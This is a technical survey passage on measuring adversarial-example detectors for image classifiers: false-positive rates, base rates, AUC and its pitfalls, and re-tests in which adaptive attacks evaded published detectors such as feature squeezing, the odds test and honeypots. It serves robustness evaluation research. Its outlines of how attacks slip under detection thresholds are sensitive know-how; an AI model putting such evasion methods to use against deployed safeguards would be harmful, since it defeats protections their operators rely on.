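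When SAEgis chose its features using an older attack, the single-layer version detected only 35% of images from a newer attack, compared with 95% when it chose them using the newer one. It had only about three false alarms, so the drop in detection was not visible from the results on clean images. Combining three layers raised the detection rate to 99%. None of these attacks was designed to evade SAEgis, so the results apply only to attackers who don't know about it.

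### Which images count as clean

An FPR measured on ordinary test images may greatly underestimate the FPR of a system that also receives dark, blurred or heavily compressed ones. Suppose a detector flags 1% of ordinary images and 20% of noisy ones, and a tenth of the incoming images are noisy. Its real FPR is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. Noisy images also help to show whether a detector flags any kind of noise. Such a detector can look excellent if every clean test image is noise-free. Feinman and colleagues included noisy images among the clean ones for this sort of comparison.

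The evaluator must also decide whether the FPR should include clean images that the classifier gets wrong. Stutz and colleagues set their threshold using only correctly classified images. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 clean images right, and the detector flags nine of those and 30 of the other 100. The FPR is 1% on the correctly classified images and 3.9% on all of them. Rejecting a misclassified image may be useful, since it prevents an error, but the system still has to handle all 39 rejections. Arp and colleagues warn against cleaning test data with information that isn't available in practice, and a deployed system doesn't know which images it has misclassified.

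*Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) presents a benchmark for attacks that replace words in a text, and describes two ways to choose the clean examples. The first takes them from texts that the attacker never altered. The second uses the originals of the attacked texts, including any that the classifier already got wrong. In the second design, the attack's success rate determines the ratio of adversarial to clean texts, which affects precision but not what the detection rate or the FPR means. Both designs leave out failed attacks, which Yoo and colleagues say a more realistic test might include.

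Results can depend heavily on which clean examples are drawn. Colombo and colleagues repeated their tests with different random samples, and on a collection of film reviews the FPR for two of the attacks varied by more than 30 percentage points. They attribute this to the choice of clean texts, but some of the variation may come from the attacked texts, because each repetition appears to draw new ones.

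### When attacks are rare

Even at a low FPR, most of a detector's flags can be false alarms if adversarial images are rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of adversarial images at an FPR of 5%, and 100 of the 1,000,000 images a system receives are adversarial. The detector flags 95 adversarial images and 5% of the 999,900 clean ones, which is 49,995. Only 95 of the 50,090 flagged images are adversarial, a precision of 0.19%. On a test set with equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, the same detector has a precision of 95%.

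If π is the share of inputs that are adversarial, then

precision = π × detection rate / (π × detection rate + (1 − π) × FPR)

Overlooking π is called the base-rate fallacy. The next table varies only the FPR, with the detection rate fixed at 95% and 100 adversarial images among the 1,000,000.

| FPR | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 0.19% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.94% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.7% |
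| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90% |

Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely help. At an FPR of 5%, precision would rise from 0.19% to 0.20%.

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), made this argument about software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. He imagined a small site that produces 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even if the software caught every intrusion, its FPR would have to be about 0.001% for two-thirds of its alarms to be correct. With a detection rate of 70% at the same FPR, 58% of alarms would still be correct. Axelsson assumed that one person would respond to the alarms. Studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most people would stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings were false.

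Precision measured on a balanced test set can be far higher than precision in use, where attacks may be rare. In one balanced test, the three-layer version of SAEgis caught all 100 adversarial images and raised one false alarm, for a precision of 99%. If one input in 10,000 were adversarial and the detector's true FPR were 1%, its precision would be about 1%.

Precision matters most when someone has to investigate each flag. If the system just asks the user for another photograph, the FPR is a better measure of the harm, because it is the share of legitimate images that the system turns away. The base rate can also change, since attackers decide how many images to send. If 50,000 of the 1,000,000 images were adversarial, half of the flags in the first example would be right. Evaluators can't know the future base rate, but they can report the detection rate and FPR so that readers can work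 out the precision for their own case.

### Which rate to fix

Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the detection rate at an FPR of 1%, so that readers can compare papers, and preferably the whole ROC curve. Work on images often uses 5%, as in SR@5. SAEgis uses 2% to compare methods on equal terms, but its paper doesn't explain why it chose 2%.

Yoo and colleagues fix the false-positive rate at 10% for text. They say that the rate should depend on how much safety is at stake and should be set lower as detectors improve. Their paper defines the true-positive rate as the share of flagged texts that are adversarial, which is precision, but their results show that they measured the detection rate. One reported value is 96.6%, whereas precision at a 10% false-positive rate can't exceed 1/(1 + 0.1) ≈ 91% with equal numbers of clean and adversarial texts, which their other figures imply.

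Colombo and colleagues instead set the threshold to catch 90% of the attacks and report the FPR, which averages 29.0% for their best detector. They cite Yoo and colleagues for the 90%, although flagging 10% of clean texts is not the same as missing 10% of attacks. Fixing the detection rate shows directly how high the FPR is at a given level of protection. However, the threshold then depends on the attack, and a deployed detector can't switch thresholds to suit an attack it hasn't recognized. On one collection of short film reviews, the FPR ranged from under 10% for the easiest attack to over 70% for the hardest. A single threshold that caught at least 90% of every attack would have roughly the highest of these FPRs.

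*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) reports the "TNR at TPR 95%", the true-negative rate when the true-positive rate is 95%. The paper probably counts ordinary images as positive, as Stutz and colleagues do, because that is the usual convention in research on unfamiliar inputs, one of its two subjects. If so, the reported figure is the detection rate at an FPR of 5%, and an entry of 90.8% means a detection rate of 90.8%. If adversarial or unfamiliar images were the positives instead, the same entry would mean a detection rate of 95% at an FPR of 9.2%.

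### Choosing a flattering threshold

Reporting the detection rate at only one FPR can make a detector look better than its rivals. Suppose detector A catches 40% of attacks at an FPR of 1% and 90% at 5%, while detector B catches 70% at 1% and 80% at 5%. The developers of either detector can truthfully claim the higher detection rate by choosing which FPR to report. A high FPR can also make a weak detector look respectable. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found that two of the detectors trained on adversarial images needed an FPR of 40% to catch 70% of attacks. Flagging 40% of images at random would catch 40% of attacks at the same FPR.

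This is harder to hide when a paper reports the detection rate at several FPRs, such as 0.1%, 1% and 5%, or reports the AUC, which averages over all thresholds. Developers can also commit to an FPR before they see any results, based on how many false alarms the system can handle. A team that receives 1,000,000 images a day and can check 100 false alarms needs an FPR of about 0.01%. A detection rate measured at an FPR of 1% is a poor guide to performance at 0.01%. Confirming an FPR that low would take at least 30,000 clean images with no false alarms.

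## Area under the ROC curve

A detection rate at one FPR describes a detector at a single threshold, while the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the FPR at every threshold. The curve starts at (0, 0), where the threshold is so high that the detector flags nothing. As the threshold falls, the curve moves toward (1, 1), where the detector flags everything. A detector that scores images at random follows the diagonal between those points. The area under the curve (AUC) is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for a random one, and many papers write it as a percentage.

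AUC is the probability that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random clean one, with ties counting half. Suppose four clean images score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and three adversarial images score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. The adversarial image scores higher in 10 of the 12 possible adversarial-clean pairs, so the probability is 10/12 ≈ 0.83. The area under the ROC curve is the same, because the detection rate is 1/3 until the FPR reaches 1/4, and 1 after that, which gives 1/4 × 1/3 + 3/4 × 1 = 10/12.

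Grouping the pairs by adversarial image gives another form:

AUC = the average, over adversarial images x′, of the share of clean images that score below g(x′)

In the example, those shares are 75%, 75% and 100%, which average 83%. So AUC is the average percentile of the adversarial scores among the clean scores.

### The case for AUC

Hendrycks and Gimpel used AUC in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* because accuracy depends on the threshold, and the right threshold depends on how a user weighs missed attacks against false alarms. AUC lets researchers compare detectors without choosing a threshold, an argument the pair also made in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, found AUC more stable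 and reliable than rates at a fixed threshold. Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, chose it as their main measure because it allows fair comparison between detectors.

A detector with a high AUC can still have low accuracy if its threshold is badly chosen. In *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks*, Sterneck, Moitra and Panda (2021) trained a detector on one attack and tested it on another. Its AUC was 0.999, but its accuracy was 50.4%, no better than guessing, because it gave nearly every image a score below the default threshold of 0.5. But about 99% of the clean images scored below 0.001, and over 99% of the adversarial images it missed scored above 0.001. A defender could have found this threshold without any adversarial images by choosing the value that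 gave an FPR of 1% on clean images.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also note that AUC is not ideal when adversarial images are much rarer than clean ones. They therefore add the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against the detection rate. Unlike AUC, this measure depends on the base rate in the test set, but half of their test images were adversarial.

### Two detectors with an AUC of 0.90

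Detector A scores 80% of adversarial images above every clean image and ranks the other 20% at random. Its AUC is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. Detector B scores every adversarial image above 90% of the clean images and below the remaining 10%, which might be blurred or noisy. Its AUC is also 0.90.

| FPR | Detection rate, A | Detection rate, B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80.2% | 0% |
| 5% | 81% | 0% |
| 9% | 81.8% | 0% |
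| 11% | 82.2% | 100% |
| 50% | 90% | 100% |

A defender who can tolerate an FPR of 5% should choose A, and one who can tolerate 11% should choose B. The AUC does not help with this choice. Hendrycks and Gimpel offer a scale, which they call debatable and imprecise, on which an AUC of 0.9 to 1 is "excellent" and 0.8 to 0.9 is "good". Both detectors are on the border of excellent, although B detects no adversarial examples at an FPR of 5%.

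B is the worst case for its AUC. If the detection rate is t at an FPR of α, the curve can be no higher than t up to that point and no higher than 1 beyond it, so AUC ≤ αt + (1 − α). Rearranging gives

detection rate at FPR α ≥ 1 − (1 − AUC)/α

A detector with an AUC of 0.90 might catch no attacks at an FPR of 10% or less. To guarantee any detections, the AUC must be above 0.95 at an FPR of 5% and above 0.99 at 1%. *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2021) reports an AUC of over 0.997 against the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and the Carlini-Wagner attack. Whatever the shape of its curve, that detector must have caught at least 94% of the test attacks at an FPR of 5% and at least 70% at 1%. At 0.3%, an AUC of 0.997 does not guarantee any detections.

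Real detectors can also have similar AUCs but different detection rates. Mavali and colleagues tested detectors of AI-generated images against attacks built on other detectors. At an FPR of 5%, one detector with an AUC of 0.633 caught 29.9% of the generated images, while another, with an AUC of 0.623 under a similar attack, caught 14.7%.

### The same problem in membership inference

Privacy researchers have had a similar debate about AUC. A membership inference attack predicts whether an example was in a model's training data. Like a detector, it scores each example and compares the score with a threshold, but the attacker computes the score, and a false positive is an example wrongly identified as training data.

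*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien et al., 2021) compares two hypothetical attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random for everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first seriously threatens anyone's privacy, even though its AUC is barely above 0.5.

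Carlini and colleagues found the same pattern in published attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier. A simple attack, which guesses that examples with low error were in the training data, was right about 60% of the time on a balanced test. But it did no better than chance at any FPR below 20%, and it identified no training examples at an FPR of 0.1%. Another attack was right only 53.5% of the time but identified 2.2% of training examples at an FPR of 0.1%. Carlini and colleagues object that AUC averages over all FPRs, including those too high for any practical attack. More than half of the simple attack's AUC came from FPRs above 50%.

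This objection applies equally to adversarial example detectors, because few systems can reject half of their legitimate inputs. The rest of the privacy argument applies less well, because a privacy attacker can succeed by confidently identifying a few people, while a detector that catches only a few attacks, however confidently, has mostly failed.

### An attack that stops below the threshold

So far the adversarial scores have been fixed, but an adaptive attacker can choose them. Suppose the detector flags scores above the 95th percentile of clean scores, which gives an FPR of 5%. The attacker lowers each adversarial image's score to the 94th percentile. Every adversarial image then passes, so the detection rate is zero. The AUC is still 0.94, because it equals the average percentile of the adversarial scores among the clean scores.

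| Percentile of every adversarial score | AUC | Detection rate at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 96th | 0.96 | 100% |
| 94th | 0.94 | 0% |
| 50th | 0.50 | 0% |
| 10th | 0.10 | 0% |

If all the images in the table fool the classifier, the last three attacks do the same harm. Their AUCs differ only because the attacks stopped at different points. An attacker who cares only about evading detection has no reason to use more perturbation budget once the score is below the threshold. Adaptive attacks often stop lowering the score once it reaches a preset value, so the AUC they produce depends largely on the value the evaluator picked.

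Even when an attack ignores the detector, the point at which it stops also affects how easily it is detected. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that an attack that stops once the wrong label has a probability of about 50% is often easy to detect, because classifiers are usually more confident than that on clean images. When they also required the classifier's probabilities to look typical, the search still succeeded on 83% of images, but the average L2 change rose from 0.43 to 1.38. *ML-LOO* (2019) addresses this by testing its detector on low-confidence, high-confidence and mixed versions of two attacks. It also reports the detection rate at FPRs of 1%, 5% and 10% alongside the AUC.

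### An AUC below 0.5

An AUC below 0.5 means that adversarial images usually score lower than clean ones, so the detector rates them as less suspicious. Reversing the sign of the score would turn an AUC of 0.1 into 0.9 on fixed data, but it doesn't protect the detector from an attacker who can adapt to the reversed score. Flagging both very high and very low scores doesn't help either if the attacker can stop at the median score of clean images.

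A score with no information would give an AUC of 0.5. An AUC of 0 means that the detector separates clean from adversarial images perfectly but in the wrong direction, although Sterneck and colleagues describe such a detector as entirely inaccurate. They found AUCs at or near 0 when the attacker could alter both the image and the classifier's inner values. The detector's accuracy in those tests was close to 50% because it generally gave the same answer for every image.

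A detector with a low AUC can still catch some attacks. If it scored 30% of adversarial images above every clean image and the rest below every clean image, its AUC would be 0.30, but it could catch 30% of attacks with no false alarms.

The AUC also depends on which images the evaluator uses for comparison. Mavali and colleagues report that their strongest attack lowered the average AUC from 0.875 to about 0. They had altered the real photographs to look generated as well as the generated images to look real. Their result therefore combines missed detections with deliberately caused false alarms, and the AUC against unaltered photographs could be higher.

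### *Learning to Verify*

A recent study reports AUC, detection rates and evasion side by side, which makes it possible to see how far they can diverge. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, to check its answers. If the classifier returns the label ŷ, the detector score is

g(x) = 1 − (the verifier's probability for ŷ)

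The system rejects an image when the verifier gives little support to the classifier's label. Each label has its own threshold, set at the 95th percentile of the scores of clean images that received that label.

The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier and learns from adversarial images made during training. For each training image with correct label y, an attack picks a wrong label r and searches for an altered image u that minimises

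ℓ(f(u), r) − ℓ(v(u), y) + 0.05 × G(u, r)

where ℓ is the usual classification error, f is the classifier and v is the verifier. The first term moves the classifier towards the wrong label, and the second moves the verifier away from the right one. The term G is small when the classifier's inner values resemble those of genuine images of class r. Vashagh and Razavi-Far call these typical values activation signatures. The attack takes seven steps of projected gradient descent within an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The verifier then learns to return y for the altered image, while staying close to the classifier's answers on clean images. The signatures play no part once training ends.

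They tested the system on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10 (a set of larger photographs in ten classes), and trained it three times on each. All the attacks were targeted and designed to account for the verifier. Three used the L-infinity budget of 8/255: projected gradient descent, an improved version called APGD, and AutoAttack followed by more projected gradient descent. The fourth was similar to the Carlini-Wagner attack, with an L2 budget of 3.0. The attacks produced the target label at least 96.4% of the time, and each test used 1,000 images for which they had succeeded. The bypass rate is the share of these images that the system accepted, so it is a conditional evasion rate.

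| Dataset | Attack | AUC | Detection at 1% FPR | Detection at 5% FPR | Bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Projected gradient descent | 0.791 | 21.5% | 38.8% | 57.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner style | 0.645 | 1.4% | 2.7% | 95.6% |
| SVHN | Projected gradient descent | 0.808 | 24.8% | 41.7% | 56.9% |
| SVHN | Carlini-Wagner style | 0.715 | 1.6% | 2.4% | 94.5% |
| STL-10 | Projected gradient descent | 0.799 | 29.0% | 46.9% | 51.3% |
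| STL-10 | Carlini-Wagner style | 0.879 | 47.2% | 62.0% | 37.6% |

The other two L-infinity attacks gave results within 1.3 points of those for projected gradient descent. The bypass and detection rates don't quite add up to 100%, probably because the bypass rate uses the separate thresholds for each label and the detection rate uses a single one.

On SVHN, the change of attack lowered the AUC only from 0.808 to 0.715, but the detection rate at an FPR of 5% fell from 41.7% to 2.4%, about half the rate from flagging 5% of images at random. With its own thresholds, the system rejected 5.5% of the successful attacks and 5.1% of the clean images. An AUC of 0.715 is "fair" on Hendrycks and Gimpel's scale, but the verifier gave almost no protection at these thresholds. The typical adversarial image scored higher than most clean images but not high enough for the system to reject it.

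The L2 attack could also make larger changes. CIFAR-10 and SVHN images have 3,072 values, so an L-infinity change of 8/255 has an L2 norm of at most √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74. This means the L2 budget of 3.0 covered every change the L-infinity attacks could make. At their original size, STL-10 images have nine times as many values, so an L2 change of 3.0 spread evenly changes each value by less than 5/255. This may be why the verifier did better on STL-10.

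Vashagh and Razavi-Far also attacked four simpler detectors by targeting each detector's own score, with an L-infinity budget. The AUCs ranged from 0.006 to 0.370, and the bypass rates were all about 97% or higher. The detector that calculates an "energy" from the classifier's logits had an AUC of 0.070 on SVHN and caught 2.4% of attacks at an FPR of 5%. The verifier had an AUC of 0.715 under the L2 attack and also caught 2.4%. Very different AUCs can therefore go with the same detection rate, although these results don't rank the two detectors, because the attacks differed.

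The verifier gets most of its advantage from being trained against an attacker who knows about it. Without this training, the AUC in one CIFAR-10 test fell from 0.817 to 0.010 and the bypass rate rose from 53.8% to 99.8%. The signatures mainly improved the verifier's accuracy on clean images, and leaving them out raised the AUC under every attack in the comparison. For the L2 attack on SVHN, the AUC rose from 0.705 to 0.738 but this brought no extra protection, since the bypass rate stayed at about 95%.

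### What AUC leaves out

AUC depends only on the detector's scores, so it doesn't show whether the altered images fooled the classifier. Suppose an attack fools the classifier on 300 of 1,000 images, and those 300 all score at the 50th percentile of clean images while the 700 failures score at the 99th. The AUC over all 1,000 images is 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.99 ≈ 0.84, although at an FPR of 5% the detector misses every image that fooled the classifier.

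*Learning to Verify* avoids this problem by using only successful attacks, but the AUC still can't be converted into a joint success rate, which depends on the misclassification rate and the evasion rate at a particular threshold. For the verifier on SVHN, the bypass and attack success rates imply a joint success rate of 91% to 95% under the L2 attack and 55% to 57% under projected gradient descent. The AUCs of 0.715 and 0.808 are also compatible with a wide range of other joint success rates.

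*Adversarial Detection without Model Information* (2022) reports joint success as a separate error rate alongside the AUC. Yin and colleagues instead include it in the curve, plotting the share of natural images that the system accepts against the joint success rate at each threshold. They found this necessary because some altered images within their budget did not fool the classifier.

### Partial AUC, logarithmic axes and the full curve

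Partial AUC is restricted to low FPRs. Dividing by the width of the range gives an average detection rate:

partial AUC = (area under the curve from FPR 0 to α) / α

With α = 5%, detector A has a partial AUC of 80.5% and detector B has 0%. Random scores give 2.5%. The attacks that stop at the 94th, 50th and 10th percentiles all give 0%, so how far they go below the threshold no longer affects the result. *LeakBoost* (2026), a paper on membership inference, uses partial AUC and the detection rate at a low FPR as its main measures and treats the full AUC as supplementary.

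The result still depends on α. If α is 10% instead of 5%, the attack at the 94th percentile gives a partial AUC of 40%, because the detector catches every adversarial example at FPRs between 6% and 10%. The evaluator should therefore set α no higher than the largest FPR that the system can tolerate. Some papers may leave out the division by α, in which case a perfect detector scores α instead of 100%.

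Logarithmic axes make low FPRs easier to see. FPRs up to 1% take up a hundredth of the width of an ordinary plot, but three-fifths of a logarithmic axis that runs from 0.001% to 100%. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the full curve on logarithmic axes and, optionally, reporting the detection rate at a low FPR as a summary. A logarithmic axis cannot show zero, so if a detector catches nothing at low FPRs, that part of the curve is missing. The test set must also contain enough clean images to measure the lowest FPRs on the plot.

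The full curve contains more information than any summary. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends it for any defence that rejects inputs, to show how the choice of threshold affects accuracy on clean data. But a curve drawn from one set of adversarial images can mislead when the attacker targeted a particular threshold. If every adversarial image scores at the 94th percentile of clean images, the detection rate jumps from 0% to 100% at an FPR of 6%, which gives the false impression that a slightly lower threshold would solve the problem. Because the attacker would adapt to the new threshold, the evaluator should rerun the attack for each threshold or use an attack that pushes every score as low as possible.

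### When AUC is a fair choice

AUC works well for comparing scores on one fixed set of images, such as when a researcher is choosing between early versions of a detector and hasn't settled on an FPR. A detector whose curve is above another's everywhere has a higher AUC and a higher detection rate at every FPR. If the curves cross, the better detector depends on the chosen FPR.

AUC is also reasonable under an adaptive attack that finds, for each image, the misclassified version within the budget that has the lowest detector score. Such an attack minimises the detection rate at every threshold, so its stopping point no longer affects the result. Yin and colleagues come close to this when they test each of their detectors separately, because they optimise the attack to mislead the detector as much as the budget allows. No attack is certain to find the lowest score, so the measured AUC may still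 be too high.

Comparing AUCs from different papers is riskier. Sterneck and colleagues claim that their detector improves on Yin and colleagues' because it had an AUC of 1 under two attack settings, compared with 0.955 and 0.950 for the earlier detector. But when the attacker knew about Sterneck and colleagues' detector and used a budget listed as 64 times smaller, its AUC was between 0 and 0.005. An attacker with the larger budget could also make the smaller change, so the AUC of 1 came from a poor choice of attack.

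## Later detectors before and after re-measurement

Detectors published after the 2017 study of ten detectors were tested more carefully. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of new defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Re-tests still found large gaps between detectors' published results and their performance against better attacks.

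*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) describes attacks on systems that combine several weak defences. Tramèr and colleagues re-tested detectors whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks, and Bryniarski and colleagues re-tested four more in 2021. Yun and colleagues report results for BEYOND, a newer detector, alongside their own. The re-measured results are all for an attacker with perfect knowledge. The last column of the table is a judgement, because nobody varied each choice separately.

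| Detector | Published claim | Attacker or test, and metric | Re-measured result | Likely reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 99.74% accuracy | Zero knowledge, weak attacks; accuracy on a balanced test | He and colleagues: evaded every time (MNIST and CIFAR-10) | Attacker's knowledge |
| Ensemble of specialists | Low confidence on adversarial images | Zero knowledge; mean confidence | He and colleagues: evaded every time (MNIST) | Attacker's knowledge |
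| Odds test | 71.4% of attacks caught | Perfect knowledge; detection rate | Tramèr and colleagues: 0% caught | Adaptive attack left abnormal confidence in place |
| Noise and step-count checks | 8.5% or 32% attack success, depending on the error function | Perfect knowledge; success rate | Tramèr and colleagues: 0% accuracy, 0% caught (CIFAR-10) | Four competing penalties and a non-standard gradient step |
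| Per-class detectors with a separate classifier | 30% robust accuracy | Perfect knowledge; robust accuracy at 5% FPR | Tramèr and colleagues: 11% | Attack spent its budget on irrelevant detectors |
| Per-class detectors alone | 55% robust accuracy | Perfect knowledge; robust accuracy at 5% FPR | Tramèr and colleagues: 37% | Attack's objective could improve without changing the label |
| Honeypots | 2% attack success | Success rate | Bryniarski and colleagues: 100% at 5% FPR | Strength of the attack |
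| Dense-layer analysis | At most 13% attack success | Five published attacks; worst accuracy 73.9% | Bryniarski and colleagues: 83% at 5% FPR | Attacker's knowledge |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | At most 9% attack success | Worst AUC for any one attack, 0.95 | Bryniarski and colleagues: 93% at 5% FPR | Strength of the attack, and the metric |
| Steganalysis | 3% attack success | Four attacks; best success rate | Bryniarski and colleagues: 98.8% at 5% FPR | Strength of the attack, and a modified detector |
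| BEYOND | AUC of about 0.99 | Zero knowledge; AUC | Yun and colleagues: 13.8% system robust accuracy at 5% FPR | Attacker's knowledge, and the metric |

### Feature squeezing and combined defences

Feature squeezing, from Xu and colleagues, runs the classifier on an image and on two simplified copies. One has fewer colour levels, and the other has passed through a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. The detector score is the largest L1 distance between any two of the three lists of class probabilities. Reducing the colour levels removes small changes to many pixels, while the filter removes large changes to a few, so it should be hard to make an attack that works despite both.

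The claimed accuracy of 99.74% was measured against the fast gradient sign method and JSMA, both weak attacks. Xu and colleagues later tested a simpler version, without the colour-reduced copy, against several Carlini-Wagner attacks. This version was 98.80% accurate on MNIST and 87.50% on CIFAR-10, but the attacker still didn't know about the detector.

He and colleagues searched for small changes to images that fooled the classifier both before and after smoothing. They kept only altered images that scored below 0.3076, the threshold Xu and colleagues had found most accurate on MNIST. The search succeeded on every image they tried. Lower scores indicate less suspicious images, and on CIFAR-10 the altered images had a mean score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for the originals.

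The next table gives the mean L2 change that He and colleagues needed for the complete detector and for each part of it.

| Defence under attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Median filter only | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Fewer colours only | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Complete detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

Colour reduction alone is probably no harder to beat than the complete detector, although the CIFAR-10 column suggests otherwise. An adversarial image that passes the detector has similar class probabilities in all three versions, so its colour-reduced copy will usually get the wrong label too. Most images that beat the complete detector should therefore also beat colour reduction, at a mean change of about 0.601. The figure of 0.945 for colour reduction probably reflects a weak attack, since rounding the colours removes the gradient.

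The MNIST result is weaker evidence against feature squeezing than its 100% success rate suggests. The change of 4.76 is about three and a half times what was needed to fool the undefended classifier, though He and colleagues call it very small. Carlini and Wagner thought that people might begin to notice a change of 3.81 on an MNIST digit. The CIFAR-10 result is stronger evidence, because a change of 0.601, if spread evenly, moves each pixel value by only about three steps out of 255.

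Abbasi and Gagné's ensemble of specialists combines an ordinary classifier with others that each learn only some of the classes. An adversarial image should make the classifiers disagree, which lowers the system's confidence so that it can reject the image. Warren He and colleagues searched for images that every relevant network gave the target label, with more confidence than the average clean image. They succeeded every time on MNIST, with a mean change of 3.87. A similarly confident attack on a single classifier needed a mean change of 3.65, so the specialists increased the change required by only about 6%.

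He and colleagues also combined three detectors from the 2017 study (the separate network, the inner-layer network and the density detector) and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. On CIFAR-10, this raised the mean change from 0.11 to 0.18, which is still hard to see. Of the images built to evade only the separate network, 96% also evaded the density detector and 43% evaded the inner-layer network. A detector that the attacker's images already evade adds no protection, but it can still add false alarms.

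### Adaptive tests that missed

The odds test, from Roth and colleagues, assumes that noise affects adversarial images more than clean ones. Call the gap between the logit of the returned label and that of another class i the lead over i. The score for class i is then

score = lead without noise − average lead with noise

The detector flags an image if this score is above a threshold for any i.

An example with invented numbers shows why the detector catches standard attacks. Suppose the returned label of a clean image leads by 8, and adding noise reduces the lead to 7. The score is the drop in the lead, which is 1. Projected gradient descent makes the model overconfident by driving the lead as high as it can, perhaps to 30. Noise cuts that lead to 10, so the score is 20. The Carlini-Wagner attack stops just after the label changes, with a lead of 0.1, which leaves the label unstable. Noise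 then puts another class ahead by 6, so the score is 6.1. Both attacks score far above the clean image.

Roth and colleagues tried an adaptive attack that averaged over the noise to find images that kept their wrong label when noise was added, but it did nothing about abnormally high confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead made the altered image's logits match those of an ordinary image from another class. This always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. A version of the detector with ten kinds of noise caught 10%, because each check had to be more lenient to keep the overall FPR fixed. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged their objective over the noise, the detection rate fell to 0%.

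They leave open whether this attack would work on an adversarially trained classifier. Earlier research had found it hard to make an image produce another class's logits on such a network, so the 0% applies to the odds test with an ordinary classifier.

Hu and colleagues proposed a detector that also checks how an image responds to noise. A second check counts the steps an attack needs to change the image's label and rejects the image if it needs too many. An attacker can pass the noise check by making the classifier very confident, but that should cause the image to fail the second check. The adaptive attack in the original paper summed four penalties without balancing the last three against one another. Projected gradient descent under an L-infinity budget normally uses only the sign of each gradient entry, but the attack's code omitted this step. With a budget of 0.1, the attack succeeded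 8.5% of the time with one loss function and 32% with another, although this choice usually changes the success rate by only a few percentage points.

Tramèr and colleagues avoided combining penalties by making a high-confidence adversarial image, then searching the straight line between it and the original for a point that passed both checks. The classifier's accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector flagged none of the adversarial images. The missing sign had weakened the defence as well as the attack, because the second check uses the same code to count steps. They think the standard method would probably have made the detector more effective. Their result is therefore conclusive for the published program but less so for the idea behind it.

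The detectors of Yin and colleagues held up better. Each class has its own detector, built with adversarial training. In one version, an ordinary classifier picks the label and the detector for that label accepts or rejects the image. In the other, the label is the class whose detector gives the highest score. Tramèr and colleagues initially expected this defence to survive because its design was simple and its developers had tested it well.

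The original adaptive attack had a weak objective. Once the classifier made a mistake, the attack tried to pass the detectors for all the wrong classes, although only one of them would be applied to the image. Against the version without a classifier, the attack could raise every detector's score by the same amount and leave the label unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues targeted each wrong label in turn and kept the best result. Robust accuracy at an FPR of 5% fell from 30% to 11% for the version with a classifier, and from 55% to 37% for the version without one.

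Doubling the number of steps and adding ten restarts reduced accuracy by only one more point, which suggests that these figures are close to the true ones. The better version therefore has some real robustness, but less than the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues got from adversarial training alone with the same budget.

Tramèr and colleagues also broke a detector for speech recognition. It transcribes the first part of a recording separately and checks that the result matches the start of the full transcript. Their attack produced the target transcript and passed the detector every time. Evading the detector raised the median L-infinity change by about 12%, from 41 to 46 on a scale of 65,536 sound levels.

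### The 2021 re-test of four detectors

Bryniarski and colleagues chose four detectors that nobody had yet broken:

- Honeypots plant hidden weaknesses in the classifier during training. An attack tends to find these easy routes to a wrong label, and the detector recognizes the inner values they produce.
- Dense-layer analysis trains a second network to recognize adversarial images from the classifier's inner values.
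- The sensitivity inconsistency detector compares the classifier with a second one that first applies a mathematical transform to the image, and treats a large difference as suspicious.
- The steganalysis detector looks for unusual relations between neighbouring pixels, using statistics designed to find messages hidden in pictures.

They used two attacks. The selective attack modifies the image to fool the classifier until it assigns the target label, then works on the detector, and switches back if the image loses that label. The orthogonal attack does the same but also removes the part of each step that would affect the other goal. The table gives the percentage of targeted attacks that achieved joint success at FPRs of 5% and 50%, with L-infinity budgets of 0.01 and 0.031.

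| Detector | Attack | SR@5, budget 0.01 | SR@50, budget 0.01 | SR@5, budget 0.031 | SR@50, budget 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Orthogonal | 100 | 93 | 100 | 92 |
| Honeypots | Selective | 99.8 | 50.5 | 99.6 | 62.8 |
| Dense-layer analysis | Orthogonal | 37.4 | 16.3 | 100 | 71.8 |
| Dense-layer analysis | Selective | 83 | 44.1 | 100 | 86.5 |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | Orthogonal | 93.1 | 76.6 | 100 | 98.4 |
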